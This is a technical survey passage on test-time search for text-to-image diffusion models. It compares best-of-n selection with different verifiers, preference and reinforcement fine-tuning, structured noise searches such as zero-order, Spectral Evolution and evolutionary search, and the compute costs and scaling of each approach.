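ImageSelect, from *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* by Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023), was an early version of the method for text-to-image models. Ma and colleagues describe it as choosing among candidates with existing question-answering and human-preference models. Other groups at the time scored candidates by their similarity to a few real reference images. Later searches were much larger. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) cites a result for SANA 1.5, whose GenEval score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 when a vision-language model picked the best of 2,048 images.

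The early work mostly used one verifier for one purpose. Ma and colleagues instead ran the same search in early 2025 with different verifiers and compared the results. Their main generator was FLUX.1-dev, with 30 steps per image at 1024 × 1024 pixels. They selected by the aesthetic predictor, by CLIPScore, by ImageReward, and by the rank-averaged ensemble of the three. For DrawBench they selected one image per prompt and had Gemini grade it. For T2I-CompBench they used 1,800 prompts, two selected images per prompt, and the benchmark's own graders. The T2I-CompBench search had a budget of 1,920 function evaluations, enough for 64 candidates. These are its scores, where higher is better:

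| Selected by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| CLIPScore | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

Selecting images with ImageReward raised the shape score from 0.52 to 0.63. Selecting with the aesthetic predictor lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58, so a user who generated 64 images per result would have done better to keep the first one. Ma and colleagues note that the predictor often favours heavily stylized pictures that depart from the text. Including it in the ensemble probably explains why the ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone.

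ImageReward may have a small unfair advantage on this benchmark, which grades colour, shape and texture with a question-answering version of BLIP. ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so the two may share some errors. But ImageReward also came first on spatial relations and number, which the benchmark grades with an unrelated object detector.

The order changed on DrawBench, where Gemini also graded originality and emotional effect. With 96 candidates per prompt, the ensemble raised the grade from 84.3 to 88.2, ahead of ImageReward (87.1), CLIPScore (86.2) and the aesthetic predictor (86.0). In a similar search with 64 candidates, the grade for originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional effect from 74.0 to 79.3, and accuracy to the prompt from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality rose only from 93.0 to 93.6, and internal consistency stayed at 97.0. FLUX.1-dev already made clean images from almost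 any seed, so a selector could gain little on those two criteria.

### Selection and preference fine-tuning

One common method of preference fine-tuning is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of images that people have compared and trains the model to make the preferred image more likely relative to the other. Another is reinforcement learning, as in Flow-GRPO, which uses groups of 24 images per prompt. Zhang and Liu point out that if training only favoured the best images in each group, it would build best-of-24 into the model's weights.

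Selection lets a user change the criterion from one request to the next, whereas fine-tuning fixes it in advance. Ye and colleagues had a vision-language model score images in the role of a photographer, an artist, a researcher or a designer, and searched the same prompts under each role. The images found under the researcher role had less background clutter, and those found under the photographer role had stronger light and shadow. Their search was more structured than best-of-n, but best-of-n can use the same scores. Fine-tuning would take four training runs to offer the same choice.

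Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's images and damage qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six existing reinforcement learning methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0. The Inception Score, which is higher when images are both recognizable and varied, fell from 30.3 to between 26.0 and 28.2. ImageReward, which was not part of the training, fell under five of the six methods, at worst from 0.92 to 0.68. Yan and colleagues' own method, designed to prevent such damage, kept the Inception Score at 29.8 and raised ImageReward slightly.

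In the DrawBench experiment of Ma and colleagues, selection raised FLUX.1-dev's aesthetic score by a similar amount, from 5.79 to 6.38, while ImageReward stayed about the same (0.97 before, 0.99 after). The comparison is rough because the models and prompts were different, but the result is consistent with the limit on how common selection can make any kind of image.

Selection also reduces variety. Ma and colleagues selected generated images of ImageNet categories with a classifier as the verifier, and found that recall fell as the number of candidates grew. Recall measures how much of the variety of real images the generated set covers. A user who wants more variety can lower $n$ for the next request, while a fine-tuned model keeps its narrower range until someone retrains it or restores the old weights.

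Training can exploit a reward more thoroughly than selecting from a limited set of candidates. When Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained models on the GenEval score alone, the images often had the right objects but a simplified or missing background. Models trained on human-preference rewards drifted towards a few recurring styles and colours. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model slowed training, but the images had similar faults once the reward reached the same level. Adding a preference reward to GenEval kept backgrounds richer for longer, though Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early. Selection also favours images that the verifier wrongly scores highly, but it can only choose from images the model already generates.

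### Does fine-tuning still help when a search follows?

Selection works on any generator, including a fine-tuned one. Ma and colleagues tested this with SDXL and a version of it trained by DPO on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of human choices used to train PickScore. DPO alone raised PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54. Searching with 1,280 function evaluations (32 candidates of 40 steps each) and a verifier ensemble that included PickScore brought it to 23.54.

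Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their own search method, which adjusts only the low frequencies of the noise. PickScore rose from 21.76 for SDXL to 22.48 with DPO, and to 23.94 with both DPO and search. In both studies search added more than DPO did, but neither table includes search without DPO. The results therefore show that a fine-tuned model can still gain from search, but not whether fine-tuning is worthwhile when search is also used.

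A separate experiment by Ye and colleagues comes close to an answer. It applied several search methods to ordinary SDXL with 200 candidates each. The last two columns of this table come from that experiment:

| Score | SDXL | DPO | DPO and low-frequency search | Low-frequency search only | Best-of-200 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.76 | 22.48 | 23.94 | 23.97 | 23.77 |
| HPSv2 | 27.64 | 29.02 | 31.63 | 31.45 | 30.86 |
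| ImageReward | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| CLIPScore | 33.05 | 36.77 | 43.67 | 43.53 | 43.30 |
| Aesthetic | 5.48 | 5.59 | 6.40 | 6.55 | 6.35 |

With 200 candidates, DPO made almost no difference to the final score. The comparison is not exact, because SDXL without search had a PickScore of 21.16 in the separate experiment and 21.76 in the other, so some setting must have differed. Step-by-step preference optimization, another fine-tuning method, kept more of its advantage. Combined with search, it had a higher PickScore (24.35) and aesthetic score (6.78) than search alone, but a lower CLIPScore (41.18).

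Every search result in the table is scored on the metric that the search maximized, so the table can't show which approach produces better pictures.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning in 2026

Bhatnagar compares best-of-n from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single image from the same model fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO. People checked the images. The 398 prompts follow GenEval's templates but did not appear in the training. The study defines an *exchange rate*, the smallest $n$ at which best-of-n from the original model is correct as often as one image from the fine-tuned model.

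With a perfect verifier, the exchange rate was about 8. A perfect verifier isn't available in practice, so Bhatnagar also used InternVL3.5-8B, a vision-language model, asking it whether each image matched the prompt and taking the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. With this verifier, the original model had not caught up even at $n = 32$.

At $n = 16$, the size of the gap depended on the judge. It was 9.3 percentage points when an image had to satisfy both an object detector and a second vision-language model. People who checked the images in two rounds found gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. The detector resembles the reward used in the fine-tuning, and it wrongly rejected more of the original model's correct images. The second vision-language model resembles the verifier that picked the images. It accepted more of the verifier's mistakes, and on its own it showed no gap. Relying on either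 automatic judge alone would therefore have been misleading. With a verifier almost five times larger, the gap in the human checks shrank to 2.3 points, though Bhatnagar warns that part of the drop may be chance.

The average also combines prompts that ask for a position with prompts that don't, and the results for the two are very different. On the four fifths that don't, best-of-16 with the vision-language model was about as good as one image from the fine-tuned model, and a person looking through the original model's images found a correct one among the first three about as often as the fine-tuned model made one. For prompts that do ask for a position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", people found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. One person per prompt looked through the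 images in order, which may have favoured the original model somewhat.

Zhang and Liu found the same division using GenEval's own judge as the verifier. Choosing among 8 images from the original model recovered 90% of the benefit of fine-tuning on prompts about objects, numbers and colours, but only 41% on prompts about relative position. On the position prompts that the original model had never solved in 32 tries, it drew both objects in 28% of its images but arranged them as requested in only 5% of those. The fine-tuned model arranged them correctly 98% of the time when it drew both.

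Fine-tuning can fix such prompts because it learns from many prompts at once. A group of $G$ images contains no correct one with probability $(1-p)^G$, and the model learns nothing about the arrangement from such a group. If $p$ is 0.03, this happens to almost half of all groups of 24. But other position prompts produce some correct images, and what the model learns from those carries over because all prompts share the same weights. Best-of-n can't benefit in this way because it starts again with every prompt.

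Very large searches make up some of the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. In Bhatnagar's study, the fine-tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 tries, while the original solved 3 that the fine-tuned model missed. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of the 20. Both studies tested the fine-tuned models on the kind of prompt they were trained for, with GenEval's wording and an automatic check of correctness. The number of tries needed to match fine-tuning could be quite different for a goal such as beauty or style.

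Selection can also help fine-tuned models. Bhatnagar found that the vision-language verifier helped the Flow-GRPO model. Liang and colleagues used best-of-n to raise the HPSv2.1 score of their own reinforcement-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, though HPSv2.1 was again the score used to select images.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Let $C$ be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, $c$ the cost of an image from the original model, $c'$ the cost of one from the fine-tuned model, and $v$ the cost of scoring an image. For $M$ prompts, selection costs $M\,n\,(c+v)$ and fine-tuning costs $C + M\,c'$. The two are equal at

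$$M^* = \frac{C}{n(c+v)-c'}$$

and beyond that number of prompts fine-tuning is cheaper. Bhatnagar works out a case with 1,000 GPU-hours of training and best-of-16, in which fine-tuning pays for itself after about 134,000 prompts. This corresponds to about 27 seconds of extra GPU time per prompt for selection. A service with 10,000 prompts a day would reach the threshold in two weeks. A person who makes 50 images a day would need more than seven years.

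The calculation is fair only if $n$ is large enough for selection to match the fine-tuned model. For prompts that don't specify positions, a person needed about three images, so selection requires two extra images instead of fifteen. This raises the threshold to roughly a million prompts, not counting the person's time. For many prompts that do specify positions, no practical $n$ is large enough.

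The compute needed for training also varies widely. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 rounds, with 384 images per round (about 115,000 in total) for preference rewards and 3,840 per round (about 1.15 million in total) for GenEval and text rendering. The threshold rises in proportion to the training compute. Fine-tuning can also reduce the compute per image. A model trained with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method in Bhatnagar's study, needs no classifier-free guidance, so each image takes half as much compute. If someone else has already published a suitable fine-tuned model, such as the Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, $C$ is practically zero for the user and selection has no compute advantage.

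## Structured search over noise without gradients

Best-of-n draws every initial noise from the same distribution, regardless of how earlier images scored. A structured search uses those scores to decide which noise to try next. This can help only if noise arrays close to a good one also tend to give good images.

He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, looked for such a pattern by plotting noise arrays on a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together and colouring each point by the ImageReward score of its image. Arrays with similar scores lay near each other, and so did partly denoised latents with similar scores. For pure noise, however, the map is weak evidence. Independent Gaussian arrays of 16,384 numbers all lie about 181 units apart, give or take one unit, so there are hardly any real neighbours to map.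 Comparing the results of searches that rely on neighbours with those of searches that don't would be a better test.

### Zero-order search

The simplest such search, as Ma and colleagues define it, has four steps:

1. Draw a random array, called the *pivot*.
2. Make $N$ neighbours, each at a distance $\lambda$ from the pivot.
3. Generate an image from each neighbour with a deterministic sampler, and score it.
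4. Make the neighbour with the best score the new pivot, and return to step 2.

One round takes $NT$ function evaluations if generating one image takes $T$. In Ma and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, raising $N$ beyond 4 made little difference, so they used additional compute for more rounds. A small $\lambda$ made the search slower and slightly less effective.

A rough calculation shows why progress is slow. Suppose $\lambda$ is small enough for the score to change linearly, and let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the noise. A step along the gradient would raise the score by $\lambda|g|$. A step in a random direction changes it by $\lambda|g|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. In $d$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The best of $N$ neighbours therefore gains about

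$$\lambda\,|g|\,\frac{e_N}{\sqrt d}$$

where $e_N$ is the same factor as in best-of-n. With four neighbours and 16,384 dimensions, this is 0.8% of what the gradient step would gain. Longer steps gain more per round, but the further a neighbour is from the pivot, the less the pivot's good score has to do with it.

### Search over paths

Ma and colleagues' second method searches among partly denoised images:

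1. Draw $N$ initial noises and denoise each one down to a chosen noise level.
2. Make $M$ copies of each partly denoised latent, and add different fresh noise to each copy, which raises the noise level by $\Delta f$.
3. Denoise all the copies by a larger amount, $\Delta b$. Use one more pass through the network to predict the clean image from each copy, and score the predictions.
4. Keep the $N$ copies with the best scores and return to step 2, until no noise is left. Then keep the best finished image.

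Each round removes more noise ($\Delta b$) than it adds ($\Delta f$), so the noise level gradually falls. Ma and colleagues start at noise level 0.11, add 0.78 and remove 0.81. If 0 means a clean image and 1 means pure noise, as in flow matching, the first round takes an almost finished image back to 0.89, where only traces of it remain, and then denoises it to 0.08. The noise level reaches zero after about four rounds.

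The best number of starting noises, $N$, depended on the compute budget. A small $N$ was more efficient when compute was scarce, and a large $N$ did better when it was plentiful.

### Random search did better than both

Ma and colleagues also ran their DrawBench experiment on FLUX.1-dev with the two structured searches, using $N = 2$ and the same budget as best-of-96 (2,880 function evaluations per prompt). Gemini gave the selected images these grades, compared with 84.29 without search:

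| Verifier used in the search | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Ensemble | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Random search did best with every verifier and raised the score it searched on the most. With ImageReward as the verifier, for example, it reached 1.58, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search and 1.49 for search over paths. The few exceptions were on scores that conflict with the verifier. With CLIPScore as the verifier, random search lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.68. Zero-order search lowered it only to 5.72, but also raised CLIPScore slightly less.

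The gaps are small, but later experiments agree. With 200 candidates per prompt, Ye and colleagues found that best-of-n beat both methods on all five rewards, with SDXL as well as FLUX.1-dev. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models Through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared search over paths with best-of-n at equal budgets, equivalent to four or eight images. Search over paths scored slightly lower in all five comparisons, though never by more than the margin of error for best-of-n. They attribute the lower scores to its even division of compute, which gives weak candidates as many new copies as strong ones.

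Ma and colleagues attribute the result to locality. Random search covers the whole noise space, while the other two methods have to improve the starting points they drew. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 96 independent images scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. From an average starting point, zero-order search has to improve the score by that much to match random search.

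Locality helps preserve variety. In Ma and colleagues' ImageNet test, random search and the structured searches all raised the Inception Score, but the structured searches lost less variety because each result stayed near its own random start. Zero-order search lost this advantage when $\lambda$ was large, and its FID began to worsen after about 1,000 function evaluations. The DrawBench test used one image per prompt, so it did not measure variety.

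Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *ITS3D*, based on text-to-3D models. In their first experiments, the objects got worse as zero-order search went on. They concluded that repeated changes had made the noise less and less like a standard Gaussian. If each round adds an independent perturbation with standard deviation $s$ to every number in the noise, the variance after $K$ rounds is $1+Ks^2$. With $s = 0.1$, it reaches 1.48 after 48 rounds.

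Zhou and colleagues then shifted and rescaled the noise before each generation to correct its mean and variance. With this correction, zero-order search outperformed random search, as did a second iterative method that moves every candidate towards those with better scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Ma and colleagues' structured searches may have done worse because they lacked this step. That is possible, but the evidence comes from 3D models, and how far the noise drifts depends on how a program makes the neighbours. Even with the correction, starting from an average image would still be a disadvantage.

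### Spectral Evolution Search

Ye and colleagues make the search space smaller. Their method, Spectral Evolution Search (2026), changes only the low frequencies of the noise, which have the most influence on the image:

1. Draw a random array and split it with a wavelet transform. The transform replaces each 2 × 2 block of cells with one coarse value, equal to half the block's sum, and three values that record the differences within the block. It then does the same to the coarse values. After four levels, each coarse value summarizes a block of 16 × 16 cells.
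2. Freeze all the difference values, which hold the high frequencies.
3. Give each coarse value its own Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and draw 10 complete sets of coarse values.
4. Combine each set with the frozen differences, reverse the transform to get a full noise array, generate the image and score it.
5. Take the five best sets found so far, and move the mean and variance of each Gaussian to match them.
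6. Return to step 3 with the new Gaussians until the budget runs out. Then draw one last set and generate the final image from it.

For SDXL, this reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256. Taking half of each block's sum keeps the variance of the coarse values at 1, so the first candidates are ordinary Gaussian noise.

The updating rule in step 5 is called the *cross-entropy method*. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of a coarse value among the five best sets, the new parameters are

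$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\hat\mu + \gamma\,\mu, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\hat\sigma^2 + \gamma\,\sigma^2$$

The smoothing factor $\gamma$ is meant to prevent sudden changes, but at its default of 0.00001 the new values replace the old ones almost completely. This rule combines what five good candidates have in common, whereas zero-order search relies on a single best neighbour. As the five become more alike, the variances shrink and the search concentrates on a smaller region.

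Ye and colleagues gave every method 200 complete images per prompt. For each column in this table, they ran a separate search to maximize that score:

| Method | SDXL aesthetic | SDXL PickScore | SDXL ImageReward | FLUX.1-dev aesthetic | FLUX.1-dev PickScore | FLUX.1-dev ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.22 | 21.16 | −0.14 | 6.19 | 22.00 | 1.02 |
| Search over paths | 5.92 | 22.95 | 1.20 | 6.45 | 22.63 | 1.35 |
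| Zero-order search | 6.21 | 22.98 | 1.31 | 6.57 | 22.95 | 1.54 |
| Best-of-200 | 6.35 | 23.77 | 1.54 | 6.80 | 23.17 | 1.67 |
| Spectral Evolution Search | 6.55 | 23.97 | 1.62 | 7.03 | 23.35 | 1.79 |

Best-of-n gains very little from additional images at this point, so it can need many more to close even a small gap in score. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-n with SDXL would need about 1,000 images to match the aesthetic score that Spectral Evolution Search reached with 200, and about 400 to match its PickScore. On CLIPScore with SDXL, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between runs.

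Spectral Evolution Search did not get the best score in every test. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, its aesthetic score was 6.11, compared with 6.19 for *particle sampling*, which repeatedly discards weak partly denoised images and duplicates strong ones.

The method combines a smaller search space with a new updating rule. Ye and colleagues tested each part separately, again with SDXL, the aesthetic score and 200 images:

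| Numbers searched | Updating rule | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies, 4 levels (256 numbers) | Cross-entropy | 6.49 |
| Low frequencies, 2 levels (4,096 numbers) | Cross-entropy | 6.38 |
| Low frequencies, 6 levels (16 numbers) | Cross-entropy | 6.29 |
| Low frequencies, 4 levels (256 numbers) | None (random search) | 6.28 |
| All frequencies | Cross-entropy | 5.96 |
| High frequencies only | Cross-entropy | 5.84 |
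| Random subspace of the same size as the default | Cross-entropy | 5.66 |

Restricting the search to low frequencies and using cross-entropy updates beat best-of-200 only when combined. Random search over the low frequencies scored 6.28, slightly below the 6.35 of best-of-200, which also varies the high frequencies. Cross-entropy updates over all frequencies did much worse than best-of-200, probably because five examples are far too few to estimate a mean and variance for each of 65,536 numbers. With six levels, a search over just 16 numbers did almost as well as 200 independent draws.

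The failure of the random subspace fits the calculation for zero-order search. Searching only $d'$ of the $d$ dimensions raises the expected gain by changing its denominator from $\sqrt d$ to $\sqrt{d'}$. But a random subspace also contains only about $\sqrt{d'/d}$ of the gradient's length, so the two effects cancel. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore helps only if the remaining ones influence the score more than average, as low frequencies do.

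The method also worked with a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. With SDXL, it reached an aesthetic score of 6.40 with the stochastic version of the Euler sampler and 6.45 with the deterministic one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the broad structure set by the low frequencies survives the added noise. A search that depended on fine details of the initial noise would work less well with a stochastic sampler.

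Ye and colleagues also measured the images on the rewards not used in each search, and their method generally led there too.

### Evolutionary search

EvoSearch, the method of He and colleagues, keeps a population of candidates instead of a single pivot. It begins with the initial noise:

1. Draw a population of random arrays, generate an image from each one, and score the images.
2. Copy a few of the best arrays, the *elites*, unchanged into the next generation.
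3. Choose parents for the remaining places by tournament. Each tournament picks a few arrays at random, and the one with the best score becomes a parent.
4. Change each parent slightly to make a child, then score the new population.

The tournaments give weaker arrays some chance of having children, which keeps the population from becoming uniform too quickly. A child's noise is

$$z_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\;z_{\text{parent}} + \beta\,\varepsilon$$

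where $\varepsilon$ is a new Gaussian array and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. The two squared coefficients add up to 1, so the variance stays at 1 however many generations the search runs. This avoids the drift that Zhou and colleagues found, without any later correction. Many evolutionary algorithms also combine two parents, but EvoSearch does not. Simply averaging two independent noise arrays would halve the variance.

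EvoSearch then searches over partly denoised latents. At a few chosen sampling steps, it selects parents from the stored latents, adds a small amount of noise to make children, and finishes denoising them. Later generations take less compute because they start partway through. EvoSearch always scores the finished image, whereas search over paths scores a prediction made from a noisy latent.

He et al. tested EvoSearch on DrawBench with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev, maximizing either ImageReward or CLIPScore. At every budget, EvoSearch did better than best-of-n and particle sampling. When the search maximized CLIPScore, the aesthetic score fell, but by less than with particle sampling.

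They also measured reward and variety by generating ten images for each of ten prompts, with 100 times the usual compute. EvoSearch had the highest reward, at 0.18, compared with 0.16 for best-of-n and 0.13 for particle sampling, but these differences are too small to mean much with ten prompts. The methods differed much more in variety. The average distance between the images' CLIP features was 1.34 for EvoSearch, 0.94 for particle sampling and 0.62 for best-of-n.

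He and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 with EvoSearch outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o with fewer than 5,000 function evaluations, or about 30 seconds on one graphics card. But the comparison used the scores that EvoSearch was maximizing, so it does not show that people would prefer EvoSearch's images. The image experiments also did not include zero-order search, so it is unclear how much the population adds to a search that starts from a single array.

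### Searching the noise added during sampling

With a stochastic sampler, a search can also choose the noise added at each step. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) treats these choices as a tree, where each level is a denoising step and each branch is a candidate for that step's noise. With only four candidates per step, an 18-step sampler has $4^{18}$, or about 69 billion, paths.

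Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in game-playing programs, explores such a tree without trying every path. It chooses a promising branch, completes an image from there, and records the image's score for every choice that led to it, so that later attempts favour the better branches. Ramesh and Mardani found that this requires a lot of computation because the number of function evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps. The search can also use only the candidates drawn at the beginning.

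Their cheaper method treats each step as a separate problem:

1. At the current step, draw a random noise array as the pivot.
2. Make $N$ candidates. With probability $\epsilon$, a candidate is an entirely new random array, and otherwise it is a neighbour of the pivot.
3. Predict the clean image that each candidate would lead to, score the predictions, and make the best candidate the new pivot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ rounds, then use the pivot as the noise for this denoising step and go on to the next one.

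The new random arrays let the search escape from a poor pivot, which ordinary zero-order search cannot do. This *epsilon-greedy* search does not account for how a choice at one step affects the options at later ones, but it can try many more candidates for the same compute. Ramesh and Mardani tested it with Stable Diffusion and with EDM, a model that generates 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures. It matched or exceeded Monte Carlo tree search and outperformed best-of-n and zero-order search. The largest improvement over images made without search was 164%. The search tended to select nearby candidates in the middle of denoising and more distant ones at the beginning and end.

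Zhang and colleagues use two simpler kinds of tree search. Their *breadth-first* search denoises several candidates together and scores the predicted clean images along the way. It makes more copies of high-scoring candidates and may drop weak ones. With ImageReward as the verifier, breadth-first search with four candidates did about as well as best-of-n with eight images, using half the compute. It scored 0.882 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.194 on SDXL, compared with 0.891 and 1.198 for best-of-n. With only four images, best-of-n scored 0.702 and 1.085.

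Dropping candidates too aggressively removes this benefit. A version that always continued from the single best candidate scored 0.667 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, below best-of-four, and varied more from run to run. Early predictions are unreliable, so the best setting for breadth-first search gave scores more weight as denoising went on.

*Depth-first* search works on one image at a time. If the image's predicted score falls below a threshold, the search adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again, so difficult prompts automatically receive more compute. On T2I-CompBench, Zhang and colleagues' depth-first search did better than both best-of-n and breadth-first search while using up to 30% less compute.

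A deterministic sampler adds no noise during sampling, so copies of a partly denoised latent would all produce the same image. Ye and colleagues therefore left three methods that rely on such copying out of their FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image comparisons.

Search over paths and depth-first search get around the problem by adding noise themselves and then continuing with the ordinary sampler. He et al. convert the flow model's deterministic sampler into a stochastic one, which adds noise at each step and adjusts the direction of movement to compensate, so that samples follow the same distribution at every noise level. With either approach, a user who wants to regenerate an image has to save all the added noise as well as the initial noise. A one-step model has no intermediate stage, so only its initial noise can be searched.

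### When structure helps

Zhang and colleagues' results show that dropping weak images partway through can help even with a budget of four images. The sampler must allow it, and the predicted images must be clear enough to score. Searching near a good initial noise needs a larger budget or a smaller space. Zero-order search did worse than independent draws with 96 images and two neighbours per round, and still did worse with 200 images. Spectral Evolution Search did better with 200 images because it had only 256 numbers to adjust.

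The starting point also matters. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their 3D searches with different seeds, the starting score correlated with the final score at 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the metric. Part of this correlation probably comes from the prompts, since an easy prompt scores well before and after a search. Still, it makes sense to spend the first part of the budget on independent draws and search around the best of them, as EvoSearch does with its initial population. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 32 draws scores about two standard deviations above average, and a budget of 96 images leaves 64 for improving it.

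A search based on neighbours also needs a score that distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. A verifier that only checks whether an image contains exactly four coins gives three coins the same score as none. Until one candidate succeeds, zero-order search has no basis for choosing a direction, and it covers less of the noise space than independent draws would. If the verifier is a vision-language model, using its probability for "yes" instead of its answer can recover some of the missing information.

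Structured search is also harder to run in parallel. Spectral Evolution Search generates 200 images in 20 rounds of ten, and each round has to wait for the previous round's scores, whereas best-of-200 can generate all its images at the same time.

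## What search costs and how its returns scale

A search over 64 candidates with 30 steps each takes 64 × 30 = 1,920 function evaluations, plus 64 runs each of the decoder and the verifier. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large took 36 seconds for best-of-4 and 72 seconds for best-of-8 on one H200, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, 64 candidates would take almost ten minutes.

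Scoring adds little time when the verifier is small. Guimarães and Perona's method decodes unfinished images and scores them with ImageReward, which lengthened runs by about 5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 13% with the much faster Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vision-language model is slower, and scoring one image can take more computation than a denoising step. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares search methods by total running time. With the small generator Wan 2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search was slightly ahead of best-of-n at large budgets when measured by function evaluations, but behind when measured by time. Over budgets of up to 300 seconds per prompt, best-of-n beat breadth-first, depth-first and zero-order search in all nine combinations of three generators and three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' finding that breadth-first search could match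 best-of-n with half the function evaluations therefore doesn't mean that it takes half the time.

### More steps or more candidates

Adding steps lets the sampler follow the path from a given noise more accurately, but the path still starts from the same noise. This is why the gains run out after a few dozen steps, while another candidate always offers a new chance. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, compared the two uses of compute at equal running time. They used the one-step model SANA-Sprint and its multi-step relative SANA-1.5. A single one-step image from SANA-Sprint scored 71.6% on GenEval, and these are the scores with more time:

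| Time per prompt | SANA-Sprint, more steps | SANA-1.5, more steps | SANA-Sprint, one step, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 74.0 (8 steps) | 63.0 (4 steps) | 75.4 (n = 2) |
| 1,100 ms | 72.2 (20 steps) | 78.8 (12 steps) | 78.8 (n = 4) |
| 1,650 ms | 71.4 (30 steps) | 79.4 (16 steps) | 80.4 (n = 6) |

SANA-Sprint got worse beyond 8 steps, as expected of a model distilled to work in a few. SANA-1.5 improved greatly between 4 and 12 steps, tied with best-of-4 at 12, and gained little after that. It makes sense to give a non-distilled model enough steps to reach its plateau before using compute on more candidates.

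### How far the gains continue

For FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, Ma and colleagues report a Gemini grade of 84.29 without search, 85.17 with 4 search iterations, 86.42 with 16 and 88.08 with 64. In random search, each iteration adds one candidate image. Each additional image raised the grade by about 0.10 points between 4 and 16 candidates, and by about 0.03 between 16 and 64.

Each fourfold increase in compute raised the grade by more than the previous one. If scores were normally distributed, the gains should shrink, from 1.03 standard deviations for the first fourfold increase to 0.74 and 0.58 for the next two. The grades come from one image for each of 200 prompts, so chance may explain the pattern. In the same group's experiment with 96 candidates, the grade was 88.18, hardly higher than with 64.

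Ye and colleagues extended the range to 1,000 candidates, using SDXL and the aesthetic score. Best-of-n flattened after about 200, while their low-frequency search was still improving at 1,000. Each candidate is a complete image generated in 50 denoising steps, so 200 candidates take 10,000 steps. Ma and colleagues' curve ends at 64 candidates, well below the 200 or so at which best-of-n flattened, so the two results don't conflict.

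The measures also differed. Gemini's grade played no part in the search, whereas Ye and colleagues plotted the same aesthetic score they were maximizing. Their curve therefore shows that the search kept finding higher scores, but not that people would see an improvement between 200 and 1,000 candidates.

The best-of-n curve flattened and the low-frequency search curve didn't because the two methods choose candidates differently. Best-of-n draws each candidate independently, and if scores are normally distributed, going from 200 to 1,000 candidates would raise the best aesthetic score by only about 0.2. Low-frequency search moves towards the best candidates so far, so its later candidates are better on average.

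A higher verifier score can also stop bringing gains on other measures. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Guimarães and Perona's method scored 1.380 on ImageReward, compared with 1.336 for best-of-4, but both scored 0.747 on GenEval.

### How much variety there is to search

Newer models tend to produce less varied images for a given prompt, which leaves a search less to choose from. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, generated several images per prompt with a range of models and found that the larger, better-trained ones produced images that looked more alike. They attribute this to training on very large datasets, which concentrates the model's output on a narrow set of likely images.

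A search could branch from partly denoised images if it used a stochastic sampler, but that sampler reduced quality. FLUX.1-dev scored lower with a stochastic sampler at 105 steps than with its usual deterministic sampler at 35 steps.

To spread the candidates out, Yu, Song and colleagues generate them together and make them repel each other. During the first few steps, the method compares each image region's features with the most similar region in any other candidate. If the similarity is above a threshold, it pushes the features apart:

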